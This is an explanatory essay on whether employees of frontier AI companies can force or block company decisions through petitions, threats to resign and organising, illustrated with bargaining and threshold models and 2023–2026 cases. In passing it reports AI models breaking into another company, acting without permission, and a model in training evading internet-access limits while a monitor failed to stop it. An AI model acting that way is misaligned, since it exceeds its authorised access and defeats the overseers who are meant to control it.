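# Collective action by AI company employees: can staff force or block a company's decisions?

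## How employees acting together can change a company's decision

Since 2018, employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) have taken collective action several times, meaning that two or more employees acted together to try to change an employer's decision. They have signed letters, declined particular work and threatened to resign as a group. The results have varied greatly.

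On a Friday in November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reversed its decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Altman was back within the week. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI began signing another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked both companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Nearly 900 people had signed by 10 March (Fortune, 2026). On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees sent their chief executive a letter opposing classified military work. Google signed a contract the same day that opened its models to classified use for "any lawful government purpose", according to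 The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

Part of the difference is the share of staff who signed, which was 97% at OpenAI. Google has about 187,000 employees according to Lee (2026), so the signers of the February letter would have been less than 0.5% of its staff even if they had all worked there. The OpenAI staff also said they would leave, while the Google staff only made a request.

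### Forms of joint action

The forms run roughly as follows, from the cheapest for the person who joins to the most expensive.

- **Petition.** Staff put a request to management, usually inside the company. The signer risks a manager's displeasure and not much else. Over 1,600 Meta workers signed one in 2026 against a programme that collects their computer-use data to train AI models, according to Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*.
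- **Public letter.** The same request, made in front of customers, journalists and possible recruits. Someone who signs by name also has future employers to think about.
- **Work refusal.** Employees decline a particular task or project while staying in their jobs. Here they withhold something for the first time, and a manager can discipline them for it.
- **Strike.** Employees refuse all work for a time and normally lose their pay for as long as it lasts.
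- **Joint threat to resign.** Employees stake the job itself, along with any shares that have not vested (shares the company has promised, which become the employee's own only on a schedule).

The order is only approximate at the top of the scale. Employees risk very little when they sign a threat to resign, but they stand to lose a great deal if management refuses to give in. A standing job offer elsewhere, like the one Microsoft had made to OpenAI's staff, removes much of that risk. A union falls outside this scale because it is a lasting organisation that can organise any of these actions. Google DeepMind's UK staff voted to form one in May 2026. How far the law protects participants depends on the form of action and the country.

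Whistleblowing differs from collective action in how it puts pressure on a company. A whistleblower can act alone, because the disclosure informs outsiders, such as a regulator, a court or a newspaper, who then apply the pressure. Employees acting together may reveal nothing new, but they put pressure on the company directly because it needs their cooperation and they might withdraw it. Either can lead to the other, as when a leaked contract prompts a petition.

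### Exit, voice and the free rider

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard names, exit and voice, to what a dissatisfied member of an organisation can do. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defines exit as withdrawing from the relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication, and adds that the two are not mutually exclusive. Resigning is exit, while petitions and letters are voice. A joint threat to resign is voice backed by the possibility of exit, and it is effective only while the people making it still work there, because someone who has already left has nothing further to withhold.

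Employees who object without leverage depend on the goodwill of the people they are trying to persuade. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* describes months of appeals to Google's leadership, after which staff learned of the signed contract from news stories shared in group chats. They lacked leverage, which is the ability to change a decision by making refusal worse for the decision-maker than conceding.

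Employees need to act in large numbers to have leverage, which is hard to achieve even when they all agree. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that even if all the members of a large group agree on a goal and how to reach it, rational, self-interested members will not act for it unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part. For example, an engineer who wants her company to drop a contract might be asked to sign a petition. She benefits if the company drops the contract whether or not she signs, and her signature probably won't change the outcome, but signing puts her career at risk. By this reasoning, her best choice is to hope that others sign. That would make her a free rider, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines as someone who receives a benefit without contributing towards its cost.

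Hundreds of people sign these letters anyway, so Olson's argument needs some adjusting. He was writing mainly about economic interests such as wages and prices, and thought his theory not particularly useful for philanthropic or religious groups. Employees who object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds are arguably closer to those groups, and may think signing is worthwhile whatever the outcome. Olson also exempted small groups, where some voluntary action is likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point to large groups, since a subgroup may gain enough from the common good to provide it alone, even if others free-ride. A few dozen engineers who run a system that nobody else in the company understands could be such a subgroup.

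The free-rider problem is worst when acting requires a large sacrifice. Signing a petition requires little, so people do it, but for the same reason management can infer little from a signature about what the signer would do next.

### The bargaining condition

A simple inequality shows when a threat should work. Management concedes when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that staff carry out the threat, L is the company's loss if they do, and C is the cost of conceding. The left side is the expected loss from refusing. A threat is credible when management believes p is high enough to matter. Rearranged, the condition is p > C/L, which gives the lowest probability that will do.

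In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company has 1,000 research staff, some of whom want it to give up a defence contract. Giving it up would cost the company $100 million in revenue and annoy the customer. The petition and the letter carry an unspoken threat that unhappy staff will leave or that candidates will turn down job offers.

| Form of action | p | L ($ million) | p × L ($ million) | Lowest p that would work |
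|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | none |
| Public letter | 0.3 | 60 | 18 | none |
| Refusal of the task | 0.6 | 120 | 72 | 0.83 |
| Month-long strike | 0.4 | 200 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Joint threat to resign | 0.1 | 2,000 | 200 | 0.05 |

Only the threat to resign succeeds, although it is the one staff are least likely to carry out. The loss from resignations would be so large that a 5% chance of them is enough to change management's decision. At 4%, the expected loss falls to $80 million and management keeps its decision. A rival's job offer that raised the chance from 4% to 10% would therefore change the outcome, even if no more employees signed.

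The other forms of action affect L and p differently. Publicity mostly raises L, by drawing customers and recruits into the dispute. Refusing a task raises p, because employees have already stopped work instead of only threatening to. Its L depends on who else can do the job, and is close to zero if another team can take over in a week. A strike's L grows with each day it lasts.

In this example, the petition and the letter fail at any probability because L is smaller than C. They can still work when the demand is small. If staff asked only that the company publish the contract's terms, and doing so cost it $10 million, the public letter's $18 million would be enough.

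Alex Turner, a researcher who campaigned inside Google DeepMind against the Pentagon deal and then left, described part of his campaign under the heading "Building internal cost for Google" (Turner, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*).

The inequality simplifies the decision. L matters only as much as the people deciding care about it, and a director who holds no shares may not care about a fall in the company's value. Nobody knows p. Staff have good reason to overstate it and management has good reason to doubt it. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI's directors were for a time prepared to test whether their employees would really quit. C includes the precedent, since a company that gives way once can expect more demands. The inequality also omits persuasion. A letter may convince an executive that the contract was a mistake, in which case conceding no longer looks like a cost.

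### Thresholds, visible counts and conditional pledges

Both p and L depend on how many people join, and each person's decision to join depends on how many others already have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. He applied the model to strikes, among other things, and expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it, because being one of a few strikers is more dangerous for them.

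His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person at 1. Those two bring in the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person at 1 were replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person would still break the window but nobody would join. The riot would end with one rioter, even though the average threshold had risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

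For any group, let r(t) be the share that has joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, once 1% have joined, 2% have thresholds of 1% or lower, so the riot grows. In the second crowd, only 1% have thresholds that low, so the riot stops there.

Granovetter concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A letter that stalls at 40 names, for example, doesn't show that the rest of the staff are content. But his threshold model probably exaggerates how fragile the process is. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to gaps between people's thresholds, presumably because someone occasionally joins before their threshold is reached and bridges a gap. They also examined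 conditions in which collective behaviour succeeds although the group has little interest in the result, so a long list of names doesn't necessarily show that staff care much about the issue.

People can respond to the number of signers only if they can see it. The February 2026 signers made this point in a letter accusing the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The public tally was just over 220 on 27 February, had passed 450 when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* appeared, and was close to 900 by 10 March. This growth fits a threshold process, but press coverage reaching more people every day would produce much the same curve.

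Anonymous signing makes joining less risky and so lowers the threshold for it. Fortune (2025) reported that over 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed a letter about the company's AI plans. The organisers of the February letter let people stay anonymous but verified each signer, which keeps the count believable. Anonymous signatures are still a weaker signal, because management can't tell whether the signers would be hard to replace, and colleagues can't hold them to what they signed. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents openly signed the April letter at Google, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026), and their names probably carried more information than the same number of anonymous signatures.

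A milder demand also lowers people's thresholds for joining. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govto* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen AI firms asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi credits much of that support to careful wording, because people who thought it too early to slow down could still sign a call for groundwork for a later intervention.

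Conditional pledges can overcome this gap. Someone who promises "I will sign if 200 others do" can register without waiting to see who goes first. Suppose an organiser asks each person in Granovetter's second crowd to promise to act if at least 50 others will. The 51 people with thresholds of 50 or lower can safely agree. Each then has 50 companions, so the pledge takes effect even though nobody has a threshold of 1. The person with a threshold of 51 joins next, and the rest follow until all 100 are acting. A pledge removes the fear of acting alone, which is half of the free-rider problem, but does less about the other half, the temptation to let others take the risk.

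*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge for AI researchers. Each pledger would agree to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the frontier companies signed the same statement. A website would show running totals for each company, with the company names disguised, and would keep pledgers' names secret until the condition was met. The condition is demanding because too few signatures at any one company would block the pledge everywhere, and the provisional list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. The proposal acknowledges that it has no risk-free way to confirm that someone works at a company without the employer finding out, and that staff on US work visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Nothing would compel people to walk out once their names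 were public, so management would still have to guess how likely they were to do so.

### When to call staff action decisive

Staff pressure is decisive if the outcome would have been different without it. Staff often win something while other people are pushing for the same thing, so we need tests to tell whether staff pressure was decisive.

To judge whether employees changed a company's decision, we need to know what the company would have done without their pressure. In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. "It worked", writes the law professor Kate Andrias (Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*). The timing supports her, but a firm answer needs evidence that Google had meant to renew. Companies' own explanations are unreliable.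 When Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology, it officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records described in The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work* show that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Even a company that rejects a demand may have softened its terms because of it.

How much credit staff deserve for a decision also depends on who else wanted it. OpenAI's investors also wanted Altman back, and some were exploring legal action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July 2026 letter. If investors or executives would have produced the same result alone, the staff at most influenced the decision and did not force it.

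The last question is whether the concession held. After the Maven protests, Google pledged not to build weapons. It removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025 and signed the classified contract fourteen months later. If the protests kept the pledge in place for more than six years, then staff decided the matter for that long, even though Google later reversed it.

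## The case for staying and organising

Employees who think their company is acting dangerously can resign, or stay and use whatever leverage their jobs give them. The argument for staying gained support in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, and the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic. Its supporters think a frontier AI company would lose so much if its researchers stopped work that even a small group could win concessions.

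### Scott Alexander's argument

Scott Alexander made the case at length on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (November 2026). He wrote the post after talking to organisers and included an address where employees can reach them, so it is partly a recruiting notice.

Alexander first argues that skilled AI researchers are hard to replace. When an employer can fire everyone who organises and easily hire others, workers depend on the law, which is why union drives at places like Starbucks become legal battles. But if a dozen of the best AI researchers threatened to walk out, he thinks the company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. He values a good researcher at tens of millions of dollars and expects that firing a group of strikers would make national news.

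As a rough illustration, suppose twelve employees threaten to quit unless the company meets a demand. Suppose also that each departure would cost the company $30 million, and that management sees a one in four chance that all twelve will leave. Refusing would then have an expected cost of 0.25 × 12 × $30 million, or $90 million. That is enough to win a demand that would cost the company $20 million, as giving outside evaluators access might. If the demand were to delay a model and give up $1 billion in revenue, it would take 134 people at the same odds, or 34 if management were certain they would leave. This calculation understates the twelve's leverage if they are the only people who understand some system, because work on it would stop when they left.

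Alexander thinks an informal group is enough. Official union status brings a right to bargain but limits campaigning on matters outside the workplace, and he doesn't expect AI employees to seek it. He reads US labour law as already giving two employees who act together most of the protection they need, and they could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. Olson's free-rider problem, where people leave the work to others because they benefit either way, is also much weaker in a small group. If one of a dozen members drops out, it makes a visible difference and the others know who it was.

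The group's demands affect who will join. Alexander suggests starting with the automation of AI research, because it threatens researchers' own jobs and so might attract colleagues who don't worry much about AI safety. He also lists whistleblower protection, the staffing of safety teams and fair treatment in disciplinary cases. Staff could set a deadline for the independent evaluators that companies promised in September 2026, or ask for the information needed to measure how quickly AI is taking over AI research. If managers ordered a switch to a model design that is harder for people to monitor, the group could question the order or refuse it together.

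He thinks a staff body could help executives too. AI companies struggle to make promises that outsiders believe, because nobody inside can enforce them. A body that would investigate and protest broken promises could change that, perhaps especially where staff already trust their leaders. The reasoning resembles the bargaining condition. Suppose a company would gain G by quietly dropping a pledge, outsiders would find out with probability q, and the company would then lose K. Outsiders can believe the pledge if q × K > G. Employees can see whether a safety team received the computing power it was promised, so an organised staff raises q. It also raises K if people would stop work over a breach. Google openly removed its pledge not to build weapons, so q was already 1 and only a larger K could have made a difference.

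Alexander adds that staff at rival companies could make pacts with each other. He urges them to act soon because automated research might start to make them dispensable as early as 2027. He doesn't cite a case in which a dozen researchers succeeded by making the threat he describes.

### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal side project, exists to help employees who want to stay and organise. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on social media on 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned. She addressed people who were wondering whether to leave too, and asked those who stayed to consider "how to use your leverage in staying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The coalition's stated aims are "stronger safeguards" and helping workers to "hold a company to its safety commitments"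 collectively.

Two months later, Astral Codex Ten described it as supporting interested employees and exploring other ways to organise. Neither account names the people who run it or gives its membership numbers, and neither reports that it has made a demand, organised a work refusal or won a concession. It is too new to be evidence for or against the view.

Many employees wanted to do something. After the Hugging Face attack, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss how to respond, according to nine people who spoke to reporters. After Coxon's resignation, some employees urged senior executives to pause development. Others joked that they had lost count of their open letters and private group chats, as The Irish Times also reported. An organiser could build on all this discussion, though signing a letter or joining a chat takes little commitment.

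### Researchers' pay and scarcity

Supporters of organising can point to recent evidence that companies give way to staff. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), a report for Axios, describes a small number of elite researchers who challenge executives and influence policy. Competition for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. They also have favourable vesting schedules and wide freedom to share their opinions online. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration largely agreed about the researchers' influence, but complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI.

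Pay on this scale is good evidence that a company would lose a lot if these people left. Its effect on how likely they are to leave is less clear. People who have already earned a fortune can afford to resign on principle, but those still waiting for shares to vest would give up a lot of money. If the "favourable" schedules let shares vest early, employees would have less to lose by resigning, and their threats to resign would be more credible.

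Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks that pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He gives two reasons. The first is that many people at the companies want to do the right thing. Such people can be persuaded without a threat. The second is that the companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

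### Greg Brockman's cancelled donation

The best-documented claim of a staff victory concerns a political donation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The group has spent heavily against candidates who favour regulating AI. OpenAI maintained that the Brockmans gave the money as private individuals.

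Many staff disliked the connection. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June the company published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had previewed the post to employees, according to internal Slack messages reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Some employees welcomed the post, but the Brockmans still planned to give another $25 million.

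At the end of September they backed out. Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). In the leaked Slack messages, employees warned that the connection was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talent to rivals such as Anthropic, according to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, *Fearing a talent exodus to Anthropic* (2026).

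Staff pressure very probably influenced Brockman, since his own explanation refers to trouble inside the company. It is harder to show that this pressure was decisive, because by June he had other reasons to withdraw. Many people in Washington believed that Leading the Future really spoke for OpenAI, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Journalists had also revealed that a marketing agency working for its sister organisation, Build American AI, was offering influencers money to warn about Chinese AI. They had linked Build American AI to anonymous accounts that posed as opposite sides of the AI debate, too. Brockman might have wanted to distance himself from all this even if no employee had complained.

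The concession also required little sacrifice. Brockman kept $25 million of his own money, and OpenAI gave up no product, customer or research. C was close to zero in the bargaining condition, so even weak pressure could have been enough. Staff didn't recover the first $25 million, and Leading the Future kept its other backers, including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had given $25 million each.

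The employees seem to have won this with a warning that people might leave. Alexander has in mind a threat, where a group says it will leave unless the company meets a particular demand. A warning is easier to give because each person can decide alone whether to go, without anyone organising the others. But staff who only warn have less control over what they get, because management can choose the easiest step that will calm people down, which in June was a blog post.

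### The Illinois and California bills

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits of AI companies.

The Illinois case has the clearer sequence of events. OpenAI had supported a bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and employees told the company they were disappointed. Within weeks, it dropped that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315, as Transformer reported. This would have been a bigger concession than Brockman's donation, because OpenAI gave up legal protection it had wanted and accepted new duties.

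OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that internal debate was good, but that the company's policy positions came from "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly it was advancing. People close to the companies told her that executives had also adapted as the political backlash against AI grew and safety incidents drew more scrutiny. Once executives saw some regulation as inevitable, they preferred to shape it.

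The super PAC's behaviour gives this second explanation some support. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, when the bill had already passed. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI, after spending millions of dollars to oppose the politician who sponsored it. Neither group employs AI researchers who could walk out. They may have been following OpenAI, in which case its staff's influence spread well beyond the company. Or they may have been responding to the same political pressure as OpenAI, and the company would then probably have changed its position anyway.

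Internal messages or drafts from the weeks before each endorsement could settle the question, if they showed whether executives discussed losing researchers or losing the vote. Without them, it is reasonable to say that staff brought the Illinois decision forward or made it stronger, but not that they forced it. The case for staff influence is weaker in California, where a late endorsement could mean that OpenAI expected the bill to pass.

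### Belfield's two conditions

The first full statement of the argument for employee power, Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), is much older than these events. Belfield surveyed six years in which AI researchers had tried to influence their employers, their colleagues and their governments. He analysed the researchers both as an epistemic community, a network of experts whose shared knowledge and values give them authority with decision-makers, and as workers bargaining with an employer. He concluded that their successes had depended on a coherent shared culture and on the bargaining power that came from high demand for scarce talent. He thought the prospects for further organising were uncertain.

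The best researchers have since gained bargaining power, while other tech workers have lost some. The pay Curi describes shows that companies now compete even harder for top researchers. According to Bansal, many other tech workers feel they are losing influence over decisions about their jobs, as employers make them use AI, monitor them with it or cite it as a reason to fire them. Kaitlin Cort, who founded a group for tech workers affected by AI, told Bansal that most people now joining it were interested in forming unions.

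So interest in unions is growing among fairly replaceable staff, while Alexander's argument depends on people who are very hard to replace. A dozen star researchers could bargain without a union, but ordinary engineers need many colleagues to join them. The automation of research threatens both groups, so it is one of the few issues that might unite them.

It is harder to say how the shared culture has changed. Many frontier companies began as research labs that valued openness, and in some ways their staff now speak more freely. Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, told the reporters that researchers had long feared seeming alarmist and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, so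 some senior staff share these worries.

But OpenAI has also shown that it will dismiss prominent safety researchers. On 1 October 2026 it fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang for what it called mishandling sensitive information. They dispute this, and wrote in an open letter that the company's statements about the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. A culture of open argument with management is less useful to organisers if employees no longer trust it to protect them.

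### What the view has to show

The firings also test the claim about scarcity. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is about to do by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI fired them even though few people have their expertise. Alexander could fairly reply that only three people were fired, not a dozen, and that they had not organised or threatened to stop work. Still, a company may be more willing to lose safety researchers than the people who train its next model. His argument works only if the staff who are willing to act are the ones whose absence would delay something management badly wants.

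There is little evidence that enough employees are willing to refuse work. Wang counted 1,386 signers of the July letter and estimated that they made up about 8–10% of all employees at frontier AI companies. If one signer in ten would refuse work, that would be about 139 people, or roughly a dozen at each company if they were spread evenly. The true share is unknown and could be one in a hundred, and the letter demanded nothing of the signers' employers. After the firings, Wang urged employees to "take a stand now". OpenAI's remaining staff had made no public comment when thezvi wrote about the case, although some may have objected privately.

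Finally, the dozen must agree on one demand, a date and what they would accept, and each must trust the others not to settle separately. They would also need an answer when executives said that a rival would go ahead anyway, which is why Alexander wants pacts between companies. The complaints about Brockman's donation could succeed without most of this, because the demand was obvious and he could meet it on his own. A demand to delay a model would be much harder to organise, because staff would have to agree on how long the delay should last and what the company must do before resuming work.

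## The case for leaving in public, and the reply that departures weaken those who stay

A worried employee can resign alone, whereas organising requires colleagues to agree. People who recommend resigning think it is the strongest action one person can take. They argue that the company loses the employee's work, and that the employee can then speak without the company's approval. The employee also gives up money by leaving, which makes their warnings easier to believe.

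There is also a moral argument for leaving. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by thezvi, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to stay, and should ideally tell others to stop too. The usual reply is that the people who worry most are the ones who leave, so each departure leaves a staff that is a little less worried and a little less likely to object.

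### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

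Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, according to Axios' *Scoop*, so Coxon could have collected his first shares by waiting another two months. He didn't say what they were worth, but the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. If he had only wanted attention, he could have waited and had the shares as well. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might gain from damage to a rival's reputation, but he criticised OpenAI just as openly.

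His announcement soon had more than 115 million views. It revealed no misconduct. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to cut corners to grow. The end of his thread was closer to a call to organise than a call to resign. In the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he asked researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions.

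Two of his colleagues agreed with him in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models pursue the aims their developers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan singles out these endorsements as what made this resignation different. Support from employees who stayed therefore gave the best-known case for leaving part of its force.

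Politicians responded within a day. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the thread "highly concerning", and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called it "exhibit number 739" in favour of a bill on an AI kill switch, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier staff warnings and included lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI.

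It is much harder to find a law that Coxon changed. Cruz pointed to a bill he was writing with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but Thune had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Six House members had proposed compulsory security audits that month. California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the day after the resignation, so the legislature had already passed it. Coxon gave these efforts a much larger audience, which may yet matter in a close vote, but they were all under way without him.

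The same difficulty applies to Anthropic. Before he left, the company had taken steps to pause training while it investigated incidents in which its models had acted without permission. Later in September, AI companies promised to admit independent evaluators, and the publicity may have sped up that promise. But the incidents were also putting pressure on the companies to do this, and Anthropic's chief executive had already signed the July letter on pacing AI development.

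### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

Robinson resigned from OpenAI about a month after Coxon left Anthropic. He had worked there for more than three years, overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles dangerous capabilities, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. In an Atlantic essay, he argued that OpenAI succeeds by trial and error, which becomes unacceptable once an error could be irreversible. His example was a model in training that got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically.

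Robinson wanted AI companies to borrow from fields such as nuclear power, where engineers add layers of protection because they expect people and equipment to fail. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI did not announce any new concession in response to him.

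He admitted in the essay that resigning from OpenAI had become "something of a cliché". Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported, and Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI the same week. Each new resignation probably attracts less attention than it would have on its own, unless the person has new information or colleagues back them up. A steady run of departures could still persuade people who would dismiss a single one as a personal grievance.

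### The OpenAI departures of 2024 and "A Right to Warn"

An earlier group of departures achieved a concrete result. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, also resigned. Leike complained publicly that safety had come second to products.

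Journalists then published the exit terms, under which former employees who refused to sign could lose shares that had already vested. Within about a week, OpenAI told former staff that it would not take their vested shares and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms (promises not to criticise the company). This is good evidence for leaving in public, because the terms applied only to departing employees, and someone had to leave and refuse to sign before the public could see the penalty for refusing. Press coverage and embarrassment among current staff, as well as Kokotajlo's refusal, helped bring about the change.

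The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" followed on 4 June. It asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress criticism about risks, create an anonymous way to report concerns to boards and regulators, support open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. All four who were still at OpenAI signed anonymously.

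OpenAI had dropped its exit terms before the letter appeared, so the letter didn't cause that change. Anthropic later ended its own secret non-disparagement agreements and stopped enforcing old ones (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). The letter may have contributed, since it had made such agreements harder to defend.

The same events also support the reply. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team within days of its leaders' departure and moved the remaining members elsewhere in the company. It had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Leike stayed in the field by joining Anthropic, but OpenAI lost a senior employee who would have asked what happened to the promised computing power.

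### How departures change the staff who remain

A hypothetical example shows the selection effect. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, in three groups with different estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Half of the most worried group resign, and the company hires replacements who share the least worried group's estimate.

| Group | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Staff before | Staff after |
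|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 30% | 100 | 50 |
| Somewhat worried | 10% | 300 | 300 |
| Hardly worried | 2% | 600 | 650 |
| Average estimate | | 7.2% | 5.8% |

The average falls by about a fifth, although nobody has changed their mind. The effect on a petition could be much larger. Suppose very worried people sign anything sensible, and somewhat worried people sign once they can see 100 names. Before the departures, 100 very worried people sign and another 300 people follow, for a total of 400. After 50 of the very worried people resign, only the other 50 sign, because the petition never reaches 100 names. The 50 resignations have reduced the total by 350 signatures through the threshold effect Granovetter described.

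Departures can also make the remaining staff more worried. In this example, the average would return to 7.2% if the resignations raised the somewhat worried group from 10% to about 14.7%. The petition would recover most of its signatures if that group became willing to sign after seeing 50 names. A quiet resignation is unlikely to have either effect, because it gets almost no publicity, yet it removes a worried employee just as a public one does. Most people who leave over safety seem to leave quietly.

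The company also loses a witness. Robinson can describe the 12 launches he worked on, but he can no longer see whether a later safety report leaves something out. His successor may be as careful and as willing to object, in which case the loss is small.

The effect of a resignation also depends on the type of work. Coxon trained models, so his resignation took a little labour away from what he feared, though a company with thousands of employees can presumably replace him. Robinson's work was meant to make OpenAI safer. When safety staff leave, the company loses the kind of labour they argue it needs more of.

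### The dispute over "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander discusses this question in "Against SURA". He coined SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for the view that AI companies, their employees and countries should stop building dangerous AI whether or not anyone else does. On this view, employees who take misalignment seriously should resign whatever their role, even if they think their company is better than its rivals.

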